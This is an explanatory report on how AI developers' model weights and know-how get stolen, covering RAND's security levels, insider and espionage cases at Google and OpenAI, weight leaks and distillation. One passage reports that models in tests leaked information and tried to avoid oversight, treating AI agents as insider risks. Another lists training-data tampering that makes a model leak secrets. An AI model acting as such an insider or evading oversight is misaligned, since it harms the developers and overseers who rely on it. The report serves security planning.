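The thief also needs chips, data and engineers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which matched leading American models on several tests. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. Even a company with very efficient methods evidently needs a lot of equipment. A written recipe may also leave out tacit knowledge, as centrifuge drawings did.

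This protection is weaker for some insights. Techniques for adjusting or prompting a finished model often require few resources, so a small team could apply them to a model that anyone can download. A thief who can't use an insight may also be able to sell it to someone who can.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, so a company that loses its weights may lose know-how as well. But someone who learns the techniques still has to pay for a training run to get weights. The researchers therefore treat protecting the weights as the starting point and add further measures to protect know-how.

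### From 38 attack methods to 44

RAND first developed its framework for model weights. For the 2024 report, its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They compiled 38 methods of attack in nine categories. They generally required that a method had worked in a real attack, but also accepted some that a majority of experts thought likely to emerge, and a few advanced ones that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

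The experts then rated how feasible each method was for each of the five attacker classes, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND used these scores as the main basis for assigning countermeasures to security levels. If a method is feasible for a class 3 attacker but not for anyone weaker, the defence against it first appears at level 3. The scores are rough, and RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than true averages. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states.

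Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their extension to insights on 20 July 2026. They list 44 methods in the same nine categories and describe six of them as new:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- placing recording devices inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing out secrets in conversation
- obtaining what former employees know
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets

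The first five would be nearly useless for copying a terabyte, but they can be enough to obtain an idea.

The two lists are less comparable than their totals of 38 and 44 suggest. Distillation has its own entry only on the 2024 list. Seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants have their own entries only on the later list, though they are not marked as new there. The kinds of method added to the later list are more informative than the difference of six.

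Each level in the table adds protective measures to those of the levels below it. The level 5 entry for weights is based on Thiergart's description.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added protection for weights | Examples of added protection for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Login with more than a password, restricted access | Software that detects intruders on important computers |
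| 2 | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider | Access only through software that resists copying | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, no personal devices |
| 4 | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output | Separate encryption keys, travel rules, searches on leaving |
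| 5 | About 1,000 experts, years, up to $1 billion, with a leading state behind them | Possibly no connection to outside networks, much simpler systems | No remote work, staff confined to one compartment, possibly housing on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. Thiergart thinks some of the usual government methods would not suit AI companies, because American security clearances are too slow for the industry and strict compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much. Many of the companies' technical staff are not American citizens, so a rule that admitted only cleared Americans could exclude people the companies can't replace.

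### Why experts put human intelligence first

Human intelligence means getting secrets by influencing people rather than computers. Experts at RAND's workshop on insights, held in San Francisco in May 2025, considered it the highest-priority threat. Ten specialists attended in person and ten contributed remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts individually.

The experts did not necessarily see disloyal employees as the main danger. RAND's category covers bribery, extortion, seduction and job candidates planted by an intelligence service, but also elicitation, in which the employee doesn't realise what is happening. The experts were particularly worried about staff who give something away in casual conversation, in a conference talk or at a social event. Under the definitions used here, these staff are unwitting insiders, and the loss counts as external.

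The ranking is also weak evidence of how often each kind of theft happens, because the experts judged whether an attack was feasible, and a feasible attack may still be rare. They rated each method yes or no, and the researchers combined the ratings and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean that many experts thought an attack was possible, even if none thought it especially easy or damaging. Readers cannot check the individual scores, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer them to Appendix D for the full results, but that appendix is about compartments.

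The choice of experts may have mattered too. Only one of the twenty was listed as an expert in AI research, and one in AI safety. Most came from security, including three who specialised in human intelligence attacks. Professional background clearly influenced some answers. Several conventional cybersecurity experts doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping were worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential.

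RAND's earlier interviews about weights only partly support the ranking. The experts interviewed broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but they differed widely on how feasible human intelligence attacks were.

The ranking is still worth taking seriously, whatever the scores, because researchers have to know an insight to use it, and they can repeat anything they know. The experts also thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and the knowledge of former employees. So the workshop supports the claim that people are a major route for know-how, but not any particular estimate of how much leaves that way.

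### Insiders alone and insiders with a state behind them

RAND groups insiders with criminal gangs at OC3, which suits a researcher with a grudge who acts alone. The same researcher becomes more dangerous once recruited by a foreign intelligence service, which can supply money, malicious software and specialists who know what to ask for. Chinese officers, for example, allegedly gave Tian Xi the software he planted at Safran. Such an operation seems to belong at OC4 at least, and a leading state's top-priority operation at OC5.

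It therefore makes more sense to classify the whole operation than the insider alone. An engineer recruited by a rival company may still fit OC3, since RAND includes industrial espionage in that category. A volunteer such as Klaus Fuchs would start at OC3 and move up once Soviet intelligence began to direct him, even though his employer would have seen no difference in his access.

Level 3 therefore does not guarantee protection against an employee who works for a capable state. The level 2 threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

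An AI agent with its own login raises the question of whether an insider has to be a person. In the policy memo *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should treat AI models with access to sensitive systems as insider risks. They point out that a model can meet the two main elements of the usual definitions, having authorised access and using it to cause harm, but that most of those definitions refer to a person. In tests, models have leaked information and tried to avoid oversight, though the authors caution that models may not behave the same way in ordinary use. A model can also cause a leak without any aim of its own, for instance when a coding assistant shows restricted code to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. For controlling access, it seems sensible to treat an agent as an insider and give it no more access than its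 task needs. For counting cases, the insider label is too broad, because an outsider may have tricked the agent, an employee may have misused it, or it may have acted in a way nobody intended. A useful record would identify the agent and include who directed it, if anyone did.

### Which insiders a developer's standard leaves out

AI developers have also written their own security standards. RAND noted in 2024 that these voluntary policies tie the required protection to how dangerous a model is, and often define each level of protection by the attackers it should stop. Such a definition can leave some insiders out of the attackers covered, even at a company that takes insider theft seriously.

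Anthropic's standard for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, originally covered theft by the company's own employees but not by insiders working for a state that had specifically targeted the company. In May 2025, shortly before applying the standard to its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic narrowed it to also exclude "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who could ask for more access to them.

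The exclusion is understandable, because it is very hard to stop someone whose job requires access to those systems. But these employees are also the best placed to steal the weights. RAND's security level 3 (SL3) is meant to protect against insiders such as a senior member of the research team, so a company could meet the revised ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026, so the 2025 wording may not reflect what the company promises now. At the end of 2026, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, the company said publicly that it needed to invest more against advanced threats from states. That statement concerns the most capable attackers and does not show how well the company could stop an employee acting alone.

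### The December 2026 assessment

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. Daily Sabah, which carried Reuters' account, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify it independently, and neither company immediately responded to the agency.

Some later coverage made the finding sound more certain than it was. Mehta's summary in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* puts both companies below level 3, omitting the possibility that they had reached it. This matters for insider theft because level 3 is the first level at which RAND's threat model includes insiders. A company just below it may have many of the right measures, but RAND would not expect it to stop most insiders reliably.

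The rating is similar to Thiergart's estimate from eighteen months earlier. She thought most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of level 4, though she stressed that this was her own impression. The two estimates are too informal to show that security did not change in between. By either estimate, neither company was likely to be ready for a determined state.

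Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, also thinks their protection falls well short of what is needed against such an attacker. According to Newmoney's *Financial Times* report, she believes the industry had been warned for years and had not acted fast enough. She wants the companies to work more closely with the American government, partly so that they can see classified assessments of the threat. Newsit reports that OpenAI responded by saying security is one of its main priorities and that it uses several layers of protection, including AI itself.

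The rating seems to concern weights, which were the main worry in the coverage, so it provides little information about how well either company protects its know-how. A developer could keep its weights on guarded servers and still let hundreds of employees read its best training methods. Newmoney adds that the assessment describes how well the companies could resist an attack and is not a finding that anyone has stolen their models.

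## What has been taken from AI developers so far

The public record of what people have taken from AI developers is short. It contains a few facts that a court or the victim has confirmed, charges that no jury has heard yet, and accusations that outsiders can't check.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-proven case is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors cited by Business Today said he uploaded over 500 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. A later indictment raised the alleged number to more than 1,000, and the evidence involved over 2,000 pages.

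The files were about the computers that train large models. They described Google's AI chips, how the chips communicate, the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. A developer needs this kind of know-how to train a large model by any method.

According to the indictment, Google's investigators found these uploads only at the end of December 2023, about nineteen months after the first one. They had just learned that Ding had presented himself as the head of a Chinese company at an investor conference in Beijing. While he was in China, a colleague had scanned his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work. Earlier that December, he had also downloaded the material to his own computer.

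The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* alleged that Ding was secretly working for two Chinese companies. One, Rongshu, offered to make him its chief technology officer. He founded the other, Zhisuan, in 2023 to train large AI models. The indictment dates Rongshu's first emails about the job to June 2022, a few weeks after the uploads began. If those emails were the first contact, Ding started as a volunteer insider, although he may have had earlier contacts that left no record.

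In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage, unlike trade secret theft, requires prosecutors to show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for it. Judge Vince Chhabria set aside the espionage convictions because the evidence did not establish this for the relevant period, but left the theft convictions in place.

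Prosecutors did have some evidence of a link to China's government, because Ding had applied to a talent programme it sponsored. The US Department of Justice quotes his claim in the application that his company's product "will help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" of an international standard. But the application refers to a company he founded in 2023, so it is weak evidence of what he intended when he began copying files in May 2022. Some press reports, including a Wall Street Journal article republished in Mint, still say that he gave the material to China, although the surviving convictions do not establish this.

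Ding faced up to ten years in prison for each theft count. In a sentence reported in September 2026, Chhabria gave him a year less one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Su Bin, who never worked for the company he helped steal from, was sentenced to 46 months.

It is unclear whether anyone gained much from the files. Prosecutors said documents showed plans to reproduce and improve Google's computing platform for China's needs. Zhisuan would still have needed very large numbers of advanced chips, which American export controls restrict, and people who knew how to keep such a system running. Ding could have supplied some of that skill, but probably not all of it.

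### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, is much less certain. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence.

According to the complaint described in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), on 30 September 2026 staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Cameras had recorded Alfozan, the man arrested, near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026) adds that he allegedly entered the room on 5 October, and that a bag found in the building that day held his wallet, his ID and a similar device.

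The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, according to Constantin's *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, a crime that carries up to five years in prison.

Later court filings contained more serious allegations. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reports that prosecutors found over 160 hours of recordings on the engineer's laptop, including at least one of a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Prosecutors also said that he had photographed a confidential document containing the terms of a deal, and that he had repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with Saudi officials. In August and September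 he was allegedly in contact with the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister. According to UA.News' *US prosecutors link former OpenAI employee to Saudi authorities*, prosecutors say he used AI to transcribe the recordings, renamed them by content and uploaded some files to Dropbox.

His lawyers replied that the government had no evidence he had acted for Saudi intelligence, and described him as an overly curious tinkerer. When the charge became public, his attorney called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or being a foreign agent.

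The FBI director and the director of national intelligence nevertheless presented the arrest as a matter of national security. The case in court has so far been narrower. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade secret theft or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. About a week later, a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of the engineer's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade secret material on his computer. These statements are hard to reconcile unless prosecutors found new evidence in the meantime or distinguish between having trade secret material and stealing it.

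Judge Alex Tse had refused bail in October because he thought Alfozan might flee. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors had cited Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. On 24 November Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. Tse said there was "no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release because of Alfozan's Saudi ties. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December. The trial was due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence planned to ask for a delay.

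OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. Constantin summarized this as nothing of the kind having been taken, which is a stronger claim. Neither statement covers what people said in OpenAI's meetings, which often dealt with unpublished research and technical progress. Recordings of those meetings could contain know-how even if no file left the company.

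If the allegations are true, Alfozan was an insider, because OpenAI had let him into the building, though it had not invited him to the meetings. It is not known whether he volunteered or was recruited. A Saudi royal had reportedly tried to hire him for a new AI venture, but that does not show that anyone asked him for secrets. By contrast, prosecutors said that Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia, had received hundreds of thousands of dollars for information on the kingdom's critics.

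### Suits over departing staff

Companies have also accused engineers of taking secrets to a competitor. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued an engineer who was leaving for OpenAI, for allegedly copying confidential files about its Grok models. It then sued OpenAI. A judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because xAI did not point to misconduct by OpenAI, but allowed xAI to file a new version. Mint reports that Apple and OpenAI have also been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs.

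These suits show what the companies suspect, and a settlement might leave the facts unresolved. Even if xAI's claim about the engineer is true, OpenAI may not have wanted or used the files. An employer can hire someone for their skill and later find that they brought documents.

US prosecutors have also charged three engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other firms and with moving confidential data to places including Iran, according to the Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. Google develops phones and many other products besides AI, so a theft from Google is not necessarily a theft of AI know-how.

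### Weights leaked by people who were allowed to have them

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, have leaked at least twice through people outside the company that trained the model. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. It shared the weights for non-commercial use with researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. Within days, programmers were running the smaller models on ordinary laptops.

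Meta could not recall the files. It asked websites to remove copies, but kept offering the models to researchers. The leak did not deter it from sharing weights. That July it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

The second leak involved the French developer Mistral. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Users noticed that it behaved much like Mistral's unreleased models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed, watermarked version of an older model that Mistral had built on Llama 2.

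Under the definitions used here, the people who leaked both models were insiders for the files they had received, because the developers had given them access. Neither Meta nor Mistral could have prevented the leaks by screening its own staff, since the recipients worked elsewhere. Marking each recipient's copy differently might have helped identify the source, but it would not have recovered the files.

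Intruders have also taken weights from a smaller company. In October 2022 NovelAI, which sells story-writing and image-generating software, confirmed that someone had broken into its code repositories. The files that then circulated online included its image models. The models were valuable to NovelAI, but it had built them on Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone could already download.

### Intrusions and open access inside OpenAI

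In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, in the best-known intrusion at a leading developer. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. It reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and it believed the hacker had no connection to a foreign government. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024.

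A Reuters investigation from November 2026, carried by The Indian Express, reports that the outside hacker took details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. OpenAI replied that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Both statements can be true if employees discussed GPT-4 in those channels, in which case the hacker needed no special access to obtain know-how.

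Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that some employees had worried about this kind of openness since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Most of OpenAI's code was in a single repository, so anyone who could read it could see the details of projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on Slack and GitHub. Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which employees often modified. Some employees who raised concerns came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

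In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, and he shared the memo with some board members after the intrusion. The title was a warning, and neither it nor the Reuters account is evidence that China had infiltrated the company.

OpenAI disputes some of these claims. It says much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, the shared repository contains neither the model weights nor all of its code, and it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work, and another said that in August 2026 an executive had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security. The critics are anonymous and describe several years,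 so some of their complaints may be out of date.

Open access to a large, confusing repository may have become riskier even where the rules have stayed the same. A stranger would once have struggled to find anything in it, which offered some protection, but AI agents can now do the searching. Alfozan allegedly used a staff AI tool to look for internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia.

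Security companies have recently claimed two more break-ins. Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to get into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached internal systems, including the shared code repository. OpenAI thanked them for reporting it and said it had acted to reduce the risk of similar attacks. Cathedral Systems said in late October that it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included business contacts and basic account records, which neither confirms nor rules out access to those channels.

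Both firms benefit from publicity about weak security, but OpenAI's response makes Hacktron's account fairly credible. Neither firm is known to have passed anything to a competitor. Still, if three researchers could reach the repository, a state with more people and patience presumably could have too.

### Distillation

Distillation needs no break-in. An outside company can open accounts with an AI service and collect answers to train its own model on.

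Training a model on another model's answers can be very cheap. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University paid less than $500 to have an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. They spent less than $100 more to train the smallest LLaMA model on those examples. In the researchers' first tests, the new model, Alpaca, followed instructions much as OpenAI's model did, although it often made things up.

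This counts as the external route because a customer may use the service but has no right to see how it works. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the customer never sees the developer's documents. It gets a large sample of the model's behaviour, which it has usually paid for, and uses it to train a new model with different weights and perhaps a different architecture. Developers typically forbid customers to use the answers to train competing models, so the customer does wrong by breaking that rule and often by using false accounts to avoid detection.

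In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA accused six AI companies based in China of industrial-scale distillation attacks. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists the targets as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that such attacks also aim to understand how a model reasons. The warning is an official accusation, which is weaker evidence than a court's finding.

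Anthropic had reported that February that three Chinese companies held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders cannot easily check its figures because only Anthropic has the account records.

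DeepSeek responded to an earlier accusation from OpenAI in a paper published in *Nature* in September 2025. It said it had trained the base version of its V3 model on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included such text deliberately. This denial predates the accusations of 2026 and covers only the first stage of training, whereas distillation is most useful later, when a developer teaches a model how to answer.

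By a rough calculation, distillation supplies far less data than is used to train a model from scratch. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many. A distiller therefore still needs a capable model of its own to start from, along with the chips and engineers to train it. But a small number of good examples can teach such a model a skill that its developer would otherwise have to work out through expensive experiments.

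### No confirmed theft of a closed frontier model

There is no publicly confirmed theft of the weights of a closed frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time whose developer keeps the weights private. The closest case is the Mistral leak, but it involved a compressed version of an old model that Mistral itself had handed over.

This silence is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. The table shows how the known losses came to light.

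| Loss | How people found out | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Google's computing know-how | Google investigated after learning of Ding's talk in Beijing | Seven convictions for theft |
| LLaMA and Mistral weights | Someone posted the files online | The files themselves, and Mensch's confirmation for Mistral |
| Details of GPT-4 | OpenAI noticed, but the public learned from the press over a year later | OpenAI confirms the intrusion and disputes its importance |
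| Recordings at OpenAI | Staff found a device | Charged, with a plea of not guilty |
| Answers from Claude and other models | Developers studied their customers' accounts | Accusations by companies and agencies |

A careful foreign intelligence service would avoid most of these mistakes. It would not post the weights online or present them at a conference, and it could run the model on its own computers without outsiders noticing. Even a developer that noticed the copying might tell only the government, as OpenAI told only its staff and board in 2023.

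Know-how is even harder to account for. OpenAI warns its staff about strangers who befriend them and ask about work, and in one of its training scenarios a spy approaches an employee at a children's playground. If an employee gave away a training method in such a conversation, both sides might keep quiet about it.

Distillation provides a little indirect evidence about whether the weights have been stolen. A company that already had Claude's weights could run the model itself and collect as many answers as it liked, so it would have much less reason to open thousands of false accounts. If the accusations are true, the companies involved probably lacked the weights of the models they were questioning at the time. But this is little evidence about the Chinese state, which might keep stolen weights from the country's own companies to avoid revealing how it got them.

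## Which threat should security planning put first

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights, so security planners at AI companies have no record of how such thefts usually happen. They can look to people who protect other secrets, but those people disagree about priorities. Some nuclear security specialists put insiders first, while corporate security chiefs have mostly focused on hackers. Others would plan against a foreign government that can use both insiders and hackers.

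### Insiders first

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Scott Sagan of Stanford argue for putting insiders first, though only at nuclear sites. They point out that insiders took part in every nuclear theft that investigators could explain, and they add that managers underrate the danger. An organisation that selects its staff carefully has good reasons to keep praising their loyalty, and its leaders may come to believe that disloyalty happens only elsewhere. For a budget, this underrating matters more than the record of thefts, because extra money usually does the most good where a defender has spent the least.

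The paper draws ten lessons from cases at spy agencies, banks, army bases and nuclear plants. Most warn against something managers like to assume, such as that somebody will act on an obvious warning sign. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, defended Osama bin Laden in front of colleagues for years before he shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009. Every evaluation in his file was positive. Removing an officer took a lot of work, the Army needed psychiatrists, and his superiors knew he would soon move to another base. Two offices of an FBI-led task force had seen his emails to a suspected terrorist, but each thought the other was monitoring them.

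Hasan's case is extreme, but the pattern seems common. In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97% had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand, and 92% acted after a setback at work such as a dismissal or demotion.

Other lessons concern the security measures themselves:

- Staff learn how the measures work. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him.
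- Staff bend the rules. A Russian institute switched off its better radiation detector every Thursday because work in the building next door set it off, and everyone inside knew.
- Single devices fail. Researchers tested 120 types of tamper-evident seal and defeated all of them, in about five minutes on average.
- Insiders can work together. They did so in about a tenth of the crimes in one database, yet no nuclear security expert in a recent survey rated such groups as highly credible.
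- Guards are insiders too. They committed 41% of the insider thefts recorded at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

The first premise is much harder to defend outside nuclear sites, because hackers can copy files from a distance. Schouten (2019), in *NC3 INSIDER THREATS*, a paper on the systems that control nuclear weapons, accepts Bunn and Sagan's point about nuclear theft but says most threats to information systems come from outside. In a 2011 survey that he cites, 58% of respondents said most attacks came from outsiders, while 21% blamed malicious insiders for most attacks. One third of respondents thought insider attacks were more costly.

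Such figures also go out of date. A 1997 Pentagon report attributed 87% of detected intrusions into the department's computers to employees or other insiders. The two sources address different questions, but it would have been unwise to plan for 2011 using the earlier figure.

Another objection is that money spent against insiders may achieve little. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that stopping every insider is nearly impossible unless a company films its staff constantly or searches them whenever they leave. Sagan is more hopeful. In CISAC's *Insiders pose highest risk to nuclear security*, an article from his research centre, he credits strict reliability programmes with keeping serious insider cases rare in the American nuclear industry. He calls them effective but "not perfect", and warns that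 success can make people complacent.

### Outside intrusion first

Until 2025, Aernout Reijmer was the security chief of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. According to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, he said security chiefs' top priority has been countering AI-driven hacking and protecting data as their own firms adopt AI.

There are good reasons to put hackers ahead of insiders. Hacking is usually safer for a sponsor than recruiting an engineer, and defences against it scale well. One software update can protect thousands of computers, while a company has to interview its employees one at a time.

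AI has probably strengthened the argument by making skilled hacking more widely available. The Indian Express reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hacktron also broke into OpenAI with the help of AI.

Reijmer described this priority more than he defended it, and he raised the best objection himself. Security chiefs who concentrate on hacking have less time for the risk that a spy will get close to an executive, and boards give that risk less attention. He estimated that 90% of the companies he knows ignore it completely because it reminds people of James Bond.

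His comments followed the resignation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, on 12 November 2026. Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that Huang had admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board does not think the company lost any secrets, so the affair is not evidence of theft. But if the suspicion is right, a foreign spy got close to the head of the world's most important AI chip company, and no network defence could have prevented it.

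### A sponsor who can use both

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, starts with the attacker rather than the route by which secrets leak. He argues that Chinese intelligence services are very likely already targeting American AI companies, and that a commercial company cannot defend itself against a determined state. He relies heavily on a report by Gladstone AI, which concluded that China's human and signals intelligence together probably already give it access to important secrets, including model weights. The report was judging China's capabilities and did not confirm a theft.

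Arnold's plan covers both routes. Companies would keep high-risk models in data centres that the government audits, and a new classification system would treat the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. Staff would need federal vetting and clearances, followed by continuous training. Medium-risk models would face lighter rules, and low-risk models would remain unregulated.

Some of the nuclear evidence also supports planning for both insiders and outsiders. Schouten describes a 1990 study for the US Department of Energy that examined 62 insider crimes in other industries. It concluded that insiders who conspired with outsiders posed the greatest risk of an attack on a nuclear site, ahead of lone insiders and groups of insiders. Money was the motive in 85% of the conspiracies with outsiders.

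Anthropic seems to expect attacks from both insiders and outsiders. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors about state hackers, insiders, job applicants with false identities and employees under pressure from outside. But companies list almost every conceivable danger in such filings, so the list is weak evidence of which risks Anthropic would deal with first.

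Arnold's plan has a similar weakness. A company that tries to stop a leading state on every route has to do nearly everything, and a company with a limited budget this year still has to choose what to do first. He acknowledges that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months. Many companies also have nothing that a foreign intelligence service would work hard to get, although Arnold's risk levels partly address that.

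### A budget with invented numbers

A small model with invented numbers helps show when the choice between these positions matters. A defender has 10 units of money and spends x against insiders and y against intrusion. With no spending, an insider's attempt has a 0.8 chance of success and an intrusion has a 0.4 chance. Every two units spent against either route halve its chance of success, so the chances become 0.8 × 2^(−x/2) for insiders and 0.4 × 2^(−y/2) for intrusion.

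| Spent against insiders and intrusion | Insider's chance | Intruder's chance | Chance for a sponsor who picks the better route | Expected thefts from three insider attempts and one intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 7.6 and 2.4 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 0 and 10 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 2.41 |

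Suppose first that a single sponsor can use either insiders or hacking and knows which is less well defended. If the defender spends everything against insiders, the sponsor will hack the company and have a 0.4 chance of success. The defender does better by moving money to the weaker side until both routes are equally likely to succeed. This happens when the budget is split 6 and 4, which gives each route a 0.1 chance of success.

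The number of past insider thefts is not part of that calculation. An industry may have seen only insider cases because it had never guarded against insiders, so nobody needed to hack it. Once it guards against them, the sponsor will switch to hacking, and the old cases will be a poor guide to future thefts.

Now suppose that attackers cannot switch, because the disloyal engineers can't hack and the hackers know nobody inside. If insiders try three times as often, the defender wants to minimise the expected number of thefts:

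3 × 0.8 × 2^(−x/2) + 0.4 × 2^(−y/2)

At the best split, one more unit of spending would prevent the same number of thefts on either side. With these formulas, the two terms are then equal, so x − y = 2 log₂ 6, or about 5.2. Since x and y add up to 10, the defender should spend about 7.6 units against insiders and 2.4 against intrusion. If insiders tried six times as often instead of three, the defender should spend one more unit against them, for a total of about 8.6.

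Frequencies are therefore useful for setting the budget only when attackers cannot switch routes. Even then, the planner needs to know how often people try each route, while databases record the successes that somebody noticed. If this company had no protection, insider attempts would succeed twice as often as intrusion attempts, so three insider attempts for every intrusion attempt would lead to six insider thefts for every successful intrusion. A planner who mistook that six-to-one ratio for the ratio of attempts would spend too much on protection against insiders.

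Planners rarely know whether attackers can switch, but they can compare the harm from guessing wrong. If attackers can't switch, a 6 and 4 split leads to 0.40 expected thefts instead of 0.35, about 15% more. If a sponsor can switch, a 7.6 and 2.4 split raises the chance of a theft from 0.10 to 0.17, an increase of over 70%. With these numbers, the balanced 6 and 4 split is the safer choice, though other numbers could change that.

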